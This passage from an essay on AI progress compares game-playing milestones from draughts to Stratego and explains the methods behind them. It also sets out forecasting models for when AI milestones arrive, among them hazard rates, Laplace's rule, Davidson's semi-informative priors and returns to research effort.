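Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the old methods directly by training small models of three types: modern transformers, "retro" transformers without four of the improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs, the standard design before the transformer. As computing power increased, the modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the four improvements together multiplied efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

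The LSTMs fell further and further behind. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Suppose an LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is computing power, and a transformer's falls in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with computing power C is then proportional to

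C^(1 − a/b).

If b were 25 percent larger than a, the advantage would grow tenfold with every 100,000-fold increase in computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with the training budget. For someone training a very small model, all the new methods together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of faster chips.

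These results also make it risky to extrapolate a rate of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger modern transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of a slightly simpler transformer. A forecaster could therefore credit a steady supply of new ideas for gains that come from growing budgets.

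The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Small errors in the slopes would change the totals a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the progress researchers had attributed to algorithms.

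Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested that suspicion with a larger grid in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They combined published methods for building a model with public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025. The newest text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest methods by only 3.7. The two contributed almost independently, unlike hardware and software for SAT solvers, and their separate effects explained 88 percent of the differences in test scores.

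This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because even the oldest model in the grid was a transformer. The models were also very small by current standards, and Patel and Han expect carefully chosen text to matter less for large ones. They add that the main benefit of many new methods was making it possible to train with huge amounts of computing power, which a small experiment can't measure.

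Swap tests on small machines can therefore miss the ideas that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small trial, or even worse than the method it should replace. Researchers with only small computers might likewise try the right idea and drop it, as may have happened with the Go networks of the 1990s.

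## Other games as a comparison group

Chess and Go differ in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference made Go take longer. Go has more legal moves and its positions are harder to score, but it also attracted less money and had no large team before DeepMind's. Other games combine these features differently, which allows a rough test. If one technical barrier held back several games, computers should have won at all of them soon after researchers overcame it, using the same method. If lack of investment held them back, each win should have followed the arrival of a funded team.

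The table lists eleven milestones, including chess and Go. The draughts dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) by AI Impacts, who warn that their data are somewhat unreliable. StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures the time from the game's release in 1998 to December 2018, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, 5–0. This win shows that AlphaStar could play at a professional level, but not that it was better than every human.

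| Game | First program | Top-human level or better | Legal moves per turn, or size | Who succeeded | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | 1994 | about 3 | Four people, tens of thousands of hours | Search, endgame databases |
| Backgammon | 1970s | mid-1990s | several hundred, counting dice rolls | One researcher at IBM | Neural network, self-play |
| Othello | 1970s | 1997 | about 10 | One programmer | Search, evaluation tuned on past games |
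| Chess | 1951 | 1997 | 35 | IBM, about 30 person-years | Search on special chips |
| Limit poker | 1970s | 2008 | 10^14 decision points | University group, with dozens of rivals | Counterfactual regret minimization |
| Arimaa | by 2004 | 2015 | 17,000 | One programmer, in spare time | Search, move ordering learned from experts |
| Go | 1960 | 2016 | 250 | DeepMind, 30–40 person-years | Neural networks, Monte Carlo tree search |
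| No-limit poker | 1970s | 2017 | 10^160 decision points | Two university groups | Regret minimization, repeated during play |
| Shogi | 1970s | 2017 | about 90 | Individuals and small groups | Search, tuned evaluation |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 10^26 | Large DeepMind team | Neural networks, human games, self-play |
| Stratego | no reliable date | 2025 | 10^535 positions | Six researchers | Neural networks, self-play, search |

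### Draughts and Othello

Computer draughts seems to have been neglected. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 positions, against roughly 10^47 for chess, yet a computer took the world title only three years before Deep Blue's victory. In 1962, a program by Arthur Samuel beat a self-proclaimed master. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996), that win went down in history as the moment when computers solved draughts. But Samuel's opponent did not win even the Connecticut state championship until four years later.

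Researchers who believed the story had little reason to work on draughts. Jonathan Schaeffer's group started its program Chinook in 1989 and needed only four people and about five years. Computers had also become much faster since 1962, so neglect can't account for the whole delay. 1994 is also a slightly early date for the milestone, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six draws.

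The date for Othello is even less informative, because it depended on when somebody arranged a match. Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in August 1997, but Othello programs had probably been stronger than people for years by then.

### Arimaa

The computer engineer Omar Syed invented Arimaa in 2002, in response to Deep Blue's victory, to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play. It uses a chess set. On each turn a player takes up to four steps, and strong pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones. A player wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board. Syed (2015) recalled a $10,000 prize for a program that could beat the best humans before 2020. The program had to run on an ordinary desktop computer, so nobody could win by using a supercomputer like Deep Blue.

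The four steps allow about 17,000 different moves per turn. Searching one turn further ahead in Arimaa therefore multiplies the work as much as searching 2.7 half-moves further ahead in chess, compared with only about 1.6 for one move in Go. If a high branching factor were enough to stop a chess-style search, computers should have beaten top human players at Arimaa much later than at Go, but they did so a year earlier.

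The winning program, Sharp, beat three strong players in 2015 by a total of seven games to two. It was written by David Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo. According to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, Wu discovered Arimaa as a student, first entered the contest in 2008 and was working as a programmer in New York when Sharp won.

Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, describes a program built like a chess program, with alpha-beta search and thousands of lines of hand-written evaluation. The main difficulty was avoiding the thousands of pointless moves in every position. Wu trained a statistical model on several thousand games by strong players to predict which move an expert would choose. The model treats a move as a collection of features, such as capturing a horse or defending a particular square, and learns a strength for each feature. Multiplying these gives the strength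 γ of the whole move. The probability that an expert picks move j is then

γ_j / Σ γ_i,

where the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a position had only two moves, one with features of strength 3 and 2, the other with a single feature of strength 1.5. The expert would choose the first with probability 6 / 7.5, or 80 percent.

In positions held back for testing, the model ranked the expert's move in the top 1 percent of its list 81 percent of the time, and in the top 20 percent 99 percent of the time. Sharp could therefore search most of the other moves less deeply. The model took about a tenth of a second to sort the moves, which was too slow to use beyond the first move of a search. For deeper positions, Wu hand-wrote rules that propose only about 3 percent of the legal moves. These rules added 80 Elo points, and a better way of judging where to place pieces added nearly as much. Altogether,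 Sharp gained about 400 points in its last year, measured in games against its older versions.

So one person removed most of the branching problem with expert games and patient engineering. Wu also pointed out that a large number of moves makes a game harder for people too. Programmers could write the evaluation by hand because material matters most in Arimaa, as it does in chess, whereas Go had no such shortcut. Monte Carlo tree search, which had transformed computer Go, had no significant success in Arimaa. This supports the view that chess methods failed at Go more because of the difficulty of evaluation than because of the number of moves.

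Few people worked on Arimaa. David Fotland stopped developing his program Bomb after 2005, but it still won the next three computer championships, as it had won the first two. Fotland (2015) notes that it also lost to the human defenders five times in a row. According to the official Arimaa results, one or two people wrote each of the top three programs of 2015. A larger field would probably have found Wu's improvements sooner. Go had many more programmers in the 1990s, and their programs still lost to children, so a shortage of programmers explains less about Go than about Arimaa.

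Arimaa was an easier target in one respect, because people had been learning the game for only about twelve years. Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck and was not yet clearly better than the top humans.

### Shogi

In shogi, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so there are more legal moves than in chess and the board doesn't empty towards the end. A common estimate is 10^226 possible games with an average length of 115 moves, which implies about 90 legal moves per turn. Looking ten half-moves ahead with the best possible pruning then means examining about 125 times as many positions as in chess, compared with 18,600 times for Go. If machines double in speed every two years, they become 125 times faster in 14 years, which gives 2011 when counted from Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

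This is close to what happened. In 2007 the shogi champion Akira Watanabe beat a leading program, Bonanza. Programs began to beat active professionals in 2013, when they won a five-game match with three wins, a draw and a loss. They won again in 2014 by four games to one, although the professionals could practise against the finished programs beforehand. By 2017 the best programs were stronger than the best humans. In 1996 the champion Yoshiharu Habu had predicted that a computer would beat him in 2015, a far better forecast than most forecasts for Go.

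In 2013 GPS Shogi beat Hiroyuki Miura, a member of the top professional class, while searching 280 million positions a second on 667 processors. That was only 1.4 times Deep Blue's speed, rather than 125 times. A year later, Ponanza beat another top-class professional while searching 3 million positions a second on a single six-core processor. Better programs must have made up for the slower search. Much of the improvement came from tuning the evaluation function automatically on professional games, an approach Bonanza had made popular.

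Freelance programmers, university groups and a few companies did this work, mostly in Japan. Four of the five programs in the 2013 match had a single named programmer. No company seems to have assembled a team like IBM's or DeepMind's before shogi programs reached the top level, and AlphaZero came later. Shogi therefore doesn't fit the prediction that wins follow funded teams. It doesn't fit the explanation that a breakthrough was missing very well either, since programs improved step by step with a method from the 1950s.

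### Poker and hidden cards

A chess program can evaluate a position from the board alone, but the value of a poker bet depends on which cards the opponent probably holds. A poker program has to infer those cards from the opponent's earlier bets, which in turn depended on what the opponent believed about the program's cards. If the program bets only with good cards, the opponent will soon notice, so it also has to bluff at the right rate. Ordinary minimax search can't calculate that rate because it treats each position separately.

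Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, finds the rate through self-play. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, for instance because only the opponent's cards differ. After each round t, the program calculates how much better it would have done at information set I if it had always chosen action a there. It adds up the differences:

R(I, a) = Σ_t [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)].

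Here v_t(I) is the value of the strategy the program used in that round, and v_t(I, a) is the value of choosing a instead. The program calculates both values counterfactually, as if it had deliberately played to reach I. In the next round, it ignores actions with negative total regret and chooses the others in proportion to their totals. If the totals are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, it raises 75 percent of the time and calls 25 percent. The average of its strategies over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

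*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this helped. By 2005, linear programming, then the best method, had solved a simplified poker game with 3.9 million information sets. CFR arrived in 2007, and by 2012 researchers had used it on games with 38 billion information sets, about 10,000 times as many. Full two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has about 14 trillion after removing symmetries. Bowling's group essentially solved it with an improved version of CFR, using 900 core-years of computation.

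The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to professionals at limit hold'em in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. The game has fewer possible states than draughts, so size can't explain why computers beat top players at it 14 years later than at draughts. Bowling and colleagues wrote that the slow progress was "not for lack of effort", as work on poker went back more than 40 years.

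Their own chronology suggests that neglect may explain more of the delay. Dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up limit hold'em only after an annual computer competition began in 2006. CFR followed within about a year and the win over professionals within two. Progress did require a missing idea, but researchers found it soon after many more people started looking for it.

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points from about 10^14 to over 10^160, close to the figure for Go. Programs grouped similar hands and bets together to make the game small enough for CFR. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that an opponent designed to exploit such programs could win over four times as much from them as if they had folded every hand. Claudico, a program of this type, lost clearly to professionals in 2015.

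Two university groups solved the problem at almost the same time, with programs called DeepStack and Libratus. DeepStack works out a new strategy every time it has to act, looking only a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. It beat professionals in a study of 44,000 hands. Libratus also re-solved parts of the game during play, but without a neural network. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that it defeated four top specialists over 120,000 hands. Its developers were one professor and one doctoral student, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, though they had the use of a supercomputer. Near-simultaneous success by two small groups with closely related ideas is what one would expect when a technical barrier is removed.

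### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, while a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands, so poker methods that keep track of every possible hand don't work in Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a network trained through self-play without search. DeepNash won 84 percent of its games against expert humans on an online platform (Google DeepMind, 2022) and ranked among the platform's top three players of all time, though the best humans remained ahead.

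Ataraxos, the program presented in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. It cost a few thousand dollars to train. The paper describes the earlier industrial work as taking dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

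Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle, because each new strategy beats the last one but has a different weakness. Ataraxos limits this by penalizing its strategy for being too predictable. Training starts with a strong penalty and large changes to the strategy, then reduces both together. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program can search through a sample of likely arrangements. The same techniques produced the best programs yet for a smaller version of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

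Stratego is the clearest case in the table of a technical barrier that money didn't remove. Chips had improved since 2022, but even yearly doubling would explain only an eightfold difference in cost over three years, and the actual difference was much larger. DeepMind's spending may still have helped, since DeepNash used a related penalty during self-play that later researchers could build on.

### Do the wins cluster?

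On dates alone, they do. Four of the eleven wins came in 1994–1997 and five in 2015–2018, while an even spread from 1994 to 2025 would put only one or two in a four-year period. (This overstates the evidence, because it is easy to find busy periods after seeing the dates.)

The methods fit the pattern less well. In the early group, the backgammon program used a neural network and the programs for the other three games used search. In the later group, only the programs for Go and StarCraft and one of the two for poker relied on deep neural networks, while those for Arimaa and shogi used refined versions of the method that had won at chess. Faster computers may be all that the five later games had in common. The pattern is clearer among games with hidden information. Polaris won a year after CFR appeared, and the techniques behind Ataraxos set records in four games at once. But no-limit poker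 took nine years longer than limit poker, so CFR had removed only one of the barriers to no-limit poker.

Large company teams preceded the wins at chess, Go and StarCraft, and such a team fell short in Stratego. Individuals or small groups were enough in the other seven games, so winning did not generally require a big budget. This is weaker evidence against neglect than it looks, because draughts and Arimaa had so few programmers that one person or a small group made the difference. Checking only for rich companies would miss this kind of neglect.

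Programs also took fewer years to master newer games. Going from beginner to champion level took about 38 years in draughts and 49 in chess, by AI Impacts' dates, but Korzekwa gives about 21 for StarCraft, and programs beat the top human players at Arimaa within 13 years of its invention. Programmers of newer games could start with faster computers and better general methods, which seem to have mattered more than years of work on the game itself. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because human players of the newer games had less time to improve. The StarCraft figure also covers two games, since the bots of 1998 played the original and AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

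Eleven games is a small sample, and not a random one. Plaat recalls that researchers turned to Go after Deep Blue's victory because they wanted a new test, and Syed designed Arimaa to resist computers. The table leaves out easy games that nobody worked on, so it probably understates how common neglect is.

The wins aren't independent either, because people and techniques move between games. Wu went from Arimaa to Go. Hiroshi Yamashita, whose forecast for Go missed by one year, also wrote a leading shogi program. Two of DeepStack's developers later worked on Generals.io, an online war game with several thousand active players. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a Generals.io program for seven days on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest humans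 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues used plain self-play, without AlphaStar's league of past opponents. Like Ataraxos, their program plays with a running average of the network's parameters from training, which made it stronger. An earlier program by two of the researchers had learned from human games and reached only the top 25. The new program also trained on a simulator that was 78 times as fast on the same hardware, so better methods were only part of the reason three researchers could do this in a week of training.

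## Forecasting with effort instead of years

If DeepMind works on a game for ten years without success, that is much stronger evidence that the game is hard than if one hobbyist does. Forecasters can account for this by measuring effort, in researcher time and money, instead of years. They would then make different predictions about the next milestone depending on whether a delay came from neglect or from a technical barrier.

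### A constant chance per person-year

Suppose neglect is the whole explanation for a delay. Researchers already have the methods they need, and each person-year of work has the same small chance of finishing the job. This chance is the hazard rate, h: the probability of reaching the milestone in the next unit of effort, given that nobody has reached it yet. After E person-years of work, the probability that the milestone is still unreached is

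exp(−h × E).

With h = 0.01, for example, 100 person-years leave a 37 percent chance of no success. If people do e person-years of work every year, they should expect to wait 1/(h × e) years. For two equally hard milestones, A and B, on which work starts in years s_A and s_B, the expected lag is therefore

(s_B − s_A) + (1/h) × (1/e_B − 1/e_A).

The first part comes from the later start and the second from the difference in staff.

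In an invented example, milestones A and B both have an h of 0.01, so each needs 100 person-years of work on average. Five people start work on A in 1950, and two people start work on B in 1960. The expected dates are 1970 for A and 2010 for B. Ten years of the 40-year lag come from the later start and 30 from the smaller staff. If B is still unreached in 1980 and a company then assigns 20 people to it, the expected remaining wait falls from 50 years to five.

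The actual dates could be very different, because the standard deviation of this kind of wait is as large as its average. The 40-year lag in the example has a standard deviation of about 54 years, and B would come first about 17 percent of the time. So a single lag, such as the 19 years between Deep Blue's win and AlphaGo's, is weak evidence about how hard or how neglected either game was.

### Waiting for a prerequisite

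With a technical barrier, h is close to zero until some prerequisite, such as a fast enough chip or a new learning method, arrives at date R. If the prerequisite comes from another field, the people working on the task can do little to change R. Doubling their number before R achieves almost nothing, while doubling it after R halves the remaining wait.

If two tasks share a prerequisite that arrives at time R, researchers reach the first milestone at R + X_A and the second at R + X_B, where X_A and X_B are the waits after R. The lag is the difference between the two waits, so R cancels out. If each wait averages four years (again an invented number), the expected gap between the milestones is also four years, whether the prerequisite took ten years to arrive or fifty. With five such tasks, researchers should reach the first milestone about ten months after R and the last about nine years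 after it.

One win after a long wait is therefore a reason to expect wins on other tasks soon, if people are working on those tasks and no other barrier blocks them, as one did in no-limit poker.

Wins can also cluster when tasks were neglected, if investors suddenly fund the whole field and effort rises on every task at once. Records of effort can help distinguish this from a shared technical barrier, which should make wins come close together even on tasks whose funding hasn't changed. Arimaa and shogi programs reached the top level within about two years of AlphaGo's win without a team like DeepMind's, so a surge of funding for those games doesn't explain their timing.

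### Learning from failure

Suppose a well-funded team has worked on a task for ten years without success. If neglect was the only obstacle, each funded year might have had a 15 percent chance of success, and the probability of ten failures would be 0.85^10, or about 0.20. If there is a technical barrier, each year might have had a 1 percent chance, and the probability would be 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Ten failures are therefore about 4.6 times as likely if there is a barrier.

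By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 82 percent confident that a technical barrier is the cause. Someone who favoured neglect by 3 to 1 should now be about 60 percent confident of this.

If the task had received only a twentieth of that funding, ten years would amount to half a funded year, and the probability of no success would be about 0.92 under neglect and 0.995 under a barrier. The ratio is 1.08, which raises an undecided forecaster's probability of a barrier from 50 to 52 percent. At that level of funding, 200 years of failure would provide as much evidence as the ten well-funded years.

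The result also depends on the 15 percent, which is a judgement about how easy the task would be without a barrier. If the figure is 5 percent instead, the ratio falls from 4.6 to 1.5. Defenders of the neglect explanation can therefore maintain it despite many failures by saying that the task needs more work than they thought.

Success is harder to interpret. If the team succeeds in year 11, the complete record favours neglect over a technical barrier by 3.3 to 1, but only if such a barrier would still have been in place that year. The team might also have succeeded because a missing prerequisite had just become available, so forecasters need separate evidence of when it did, such as a swap test.

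Economists use similar models to study how research teams share work. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023), a project is either feasible, with success arriving at a rate λ per unit of effort, or impossible. If the researchers start with confidence p that it is feasible, then after K units of failed effort their confidence is

p e^(−λK) / (p e^(−λK) + 1 − p).

The estimated chance of solving a problem soon falls only while somebody is working on it. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) considers a researcher who can try several approaches, each with its own unknown rate of success. The best plan is to start a new approach only after giving every existing one a certain amount of effort, which rises with the number of approaches already tried.

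The computer Go teams of the 1990s mostly tried versions of one approach, hand-written evaluation. Their failures were strong evidence against that approach but weaker evidence about how hard Go would be with other methods.

### Laplace's rule

So far h has been either known or one of two values. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases where nobody knows the chance of success. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after S successes in T trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

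(S + 1) / (T + 2).

For a milestone that nobody has reached, this is 1/(T + 2). Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. AI research is usually said to have begun in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

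Davidson didn't trust this answer, because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. Counting months instead of years as trials raises the ten-year figure to over 99 percent, although nothing about the research has changed.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed the dependence on the unit of time. They imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. By Laplace's rule, the chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if a trial is a decade, but 11/21 if it is a year. In general, if one divides the past T years into N periods, the chance of no event in the next t years is

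(N + 1) / (N + N t/T + 1).

As the periods get shorter and N grows, this approaches

1 / (1 + t/T) = T / (T + t),

which is 1/2 for the earthquakes. After S events in a fixed period of observation, the chance of no event becomes (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)). If the observation period deliberately starts at the first event, the exponent is −S, because that event was certain to be in the data.

The formula works just as well with person-years in place of years. After E person-years of failed effort, a further e person-years have an e/(E + e) chance of success, so doubling the total effort gives a 50 percent chance. By the rough estimate given earlier, Go programmers who entered tournaments had put in 110 person-years by 2000, and AlphaGo took 30 to 40. The rule would have given AlphaGo's team at most about a 27 percent chance, because counting other work on Go would lower the figure. AlphaGo's success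 is mild evidence that something other than labour had changed, though we are only looking at this project because it succeeded.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* reaches the same formula from a model without any luck. It assumes that people solve a problem as soon as they have spent a fixed amount D on it, but that nobody knows D or even its rough size. If they have already spent E without success, the chance that a further e won't be enough is

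(E / (E + e))^α,

which is called a Pareto distribution. With α = 1, this is Sevilla and Erdil's rule, so the forecast can be the same whether success depends on luck or on a hidden finish line. With α = 0.5, doubling the effort gives only a 29 percent chance. Pure reasoning can't settle the value of α, and *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests estimating it from problems that people have already solved.

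Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic when there is good reason to think a problem is hard. After one year of failed work on any problem, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the second year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson dealt with this excess of optimism by choosing a much lower chance of success at the start. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of

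1 / (N + n/v).

The parameter v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, determines how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. If that estimate was 1 in 100 and fifty trials have failed, the estimate becomes 1 in 150 if v is 1, 1 in 105 if v is 10, and 1 in 600 if v is 0.1. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Over many trials, v plays the same role as α in the Pareto distribution.

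Davidson's best guess for N, with each year as a trial, was 300. He based it on comparisons with other ambitious projects, including 11 successful scientific and technological efforts with a median duration of 75 years. He considered all these comparisons weak and thought a reasonable person could choose a value at least three times higher or lower.

The framework also needs a date from which to count failures, and choosing a later date is one way to represent a barrier. If nobody could have built AGI before computers reached a certain speed, failures before then are no evidence about the chance of success afterwards. With N = 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9 to 12 percent. With N = 1,000, the move makes almost no difference, because such a pessimistic forecaster had learned little from the earlier failures.

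Davidson defined a trial not only as a year but also as either a 1 percent increase in total researcher-years or a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. The results varied greatly with the definition.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 percent more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
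| 1 percent more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

*Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021*

These forecasts are out of date because they don't account for what AI systems have done since 2021. But the rows of the table match the rival explanations for a delay fairly well. Someone who blames neglect would naturally measure effort in researcher-years, while someone who blames slow machines would use computing power. In the central forecast, Davidson gave each row an initial weight of 30 percent, and gave 10 percent to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights by how well each hypothesis had predicted the failures so far. This is the Bayesian comparison described earlier, with more hypotheses.

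The reason for counting percentage increases comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the level of technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how past progress affects later work. If φ is below 1, integrating the equation shows that A eventually grows in proportion to a power of the total researcher-years. Each 1 percent increase in total work then improves the technology by a roughly constant percentage. Davidson assumes that every such improvement has an equal chance of leading to AGI.

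The chance per person-year therefore falls as the total grows, whereas the simple hazard model kept it constant. Suppose a company adds 40 person-years of work to a field that has had 20. This triples the total, which is equivalent to about 110 trials. In a field that has had 2,000 person-years, the same project is equivalent to two trials. If this is right, a single team can transform a small field, as Christiano argued about Go, but would barely affect a large one.

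Davidson also estimated how much computing power AI research was worth. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold over seven years. Total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled over that time, so one doubling of research was worth about five and a half doublings of computing power.

### Returns to research effort

A more direct way to find out what extra effort achieves is to fit Jones's model to data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the general form

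(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ,

where I is the research done per year and θ is a constant. A high λ means that more research speeds up progress a lot, and a high β means that progress quickly gets harder as technology improves. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If research grows by 10 percent a year for long enough, the technology ends up improving by about 10 × r percent a year.

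Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measured progress by how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. They estimated β at 0.476, λ at 0.392 and r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 for r.

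These values imply that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31 percent. An improvement ten years away would then arrive in 7.6 years, or in about four years with ten times as many tests. The 7.6 years is close to the seven to seven and a half years implied by the AI researchers' survey answers, but this may be a coincidence, since the number of tests depends on computing power as well as on people's work.

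A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency, 55 percent a year, by the growth rate of testing, 23 percent. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. The method works best when both rates have been steady for a long time, but Stockfish's progress included a sudden jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for evaluation. Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for jumps but treats them as random, so a forecaster can't use r to determine whether the lack of that idea had been holding the program back.

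For each of four other fields, they had only one long-run rate of progress, so they combined it with broad assumptions about the likely values of λ and β. They measured research by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
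| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The SAT estimate is especially weak because its rate of progress is based on Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and on an assumption that hardware speed doubles every two years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) nevertheless uses all five estimates to forecast what happens once AI systems do AI research, where r above 1 would mean accelerating progress.

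Even establishing that research effort made a difference is hard. Erdil and colleagues could reject λ = 0 for Stockfish (p = 0.004), but not for productivity in the whole US economy, despite having 67 years of data. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that those years provided only about as much information as three independent observations for separating λ from β.

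### Missing records

All these methods need a record of effort, and good records are rare. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* still listed the past and present size of the AI field as something to estimate. Davidson found estimates of growth in AI research ranging from 3 to 21 percent a year. With the central value of N, the chance of AGI by 2036 varies from 3.2 to 11 percent across that range.

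Researchers also have to decide whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues explain that for a chess program, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count often grows much faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing. Neither count would include the image-recognition research that AlphaGo depended on.

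Mathematical conjectures are better dated, but the amount of work spent on them is no better recorded. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures get solved at a nearly constant rate. Half are still open after 117 years, which implies about a 0.6 percent chance of being solved each year. But the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. From this, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* infers that each doubling of total effort solves about the same share of problems, as in Davidson's model.

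That inference assumes effort on these conjectures grew along with the profession. But an open problem may go decades without anyone working on it. Scientific American reports that language models have helped with many niche problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by searching the literature or combining known theorems. Some of those problems probably stayed open because few people had looked at them.

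Even people who agree about AI's history may not change their forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016, discussed with other forecasters how to extrapolate from decades of very little investment in AI. When he seemed to change someone's mind, their estimate of when human-level AI would arrive rarely moved much. He suspected that such arguments were not the real basis for their estimates, and perhaps not for his own.

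### Problems that look ready

Researchers and investors prefer problems they think they can solve, so effort and success may rise together even when the effort contributes little. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks are ready to be solved and 50 are blocked, and that investors fund 40 of the ready tasks and 10 of the blocked ones. A funded year has a 15 percent chance of success on a ready task and a 1 percent chance on a blocked one. The funded tasks would succeed at an average rate of about 12 percent a year. If investors then funded the other 50 tasks, those would succeed at a rate of only about 4 percent a year.

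In this invented example, 80 percent of the unfunded tasks are blocked, so a lack of funding is evidence of a barrier. A forecaster can therefore learn something from ten years with almost no funding, if the investors were good judges. But investors can be wrong, as researchers were when they neglected draughts.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this problem could have biased their Stockfish estimate in either direction. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort, such as a rich patron's fondness for a particular game. They could not find a suitable case with enough data.

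### Progress short of success

If a model records only success or failure, the probability it gives can also fall as a field gets close to its goal. With years of failure counted from the first Go program in 1968, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 6 percent chance in 1998 that a program would beat a top professional within two years. By 2014, after 16 more years of failure, the chance has fallen to 4 percent. Yet programs had improved greatly. In 1998 they lost to strong players even with a handicap of 25 or more stones, and by 2014 they had beaten a top professional with a handicap of four.

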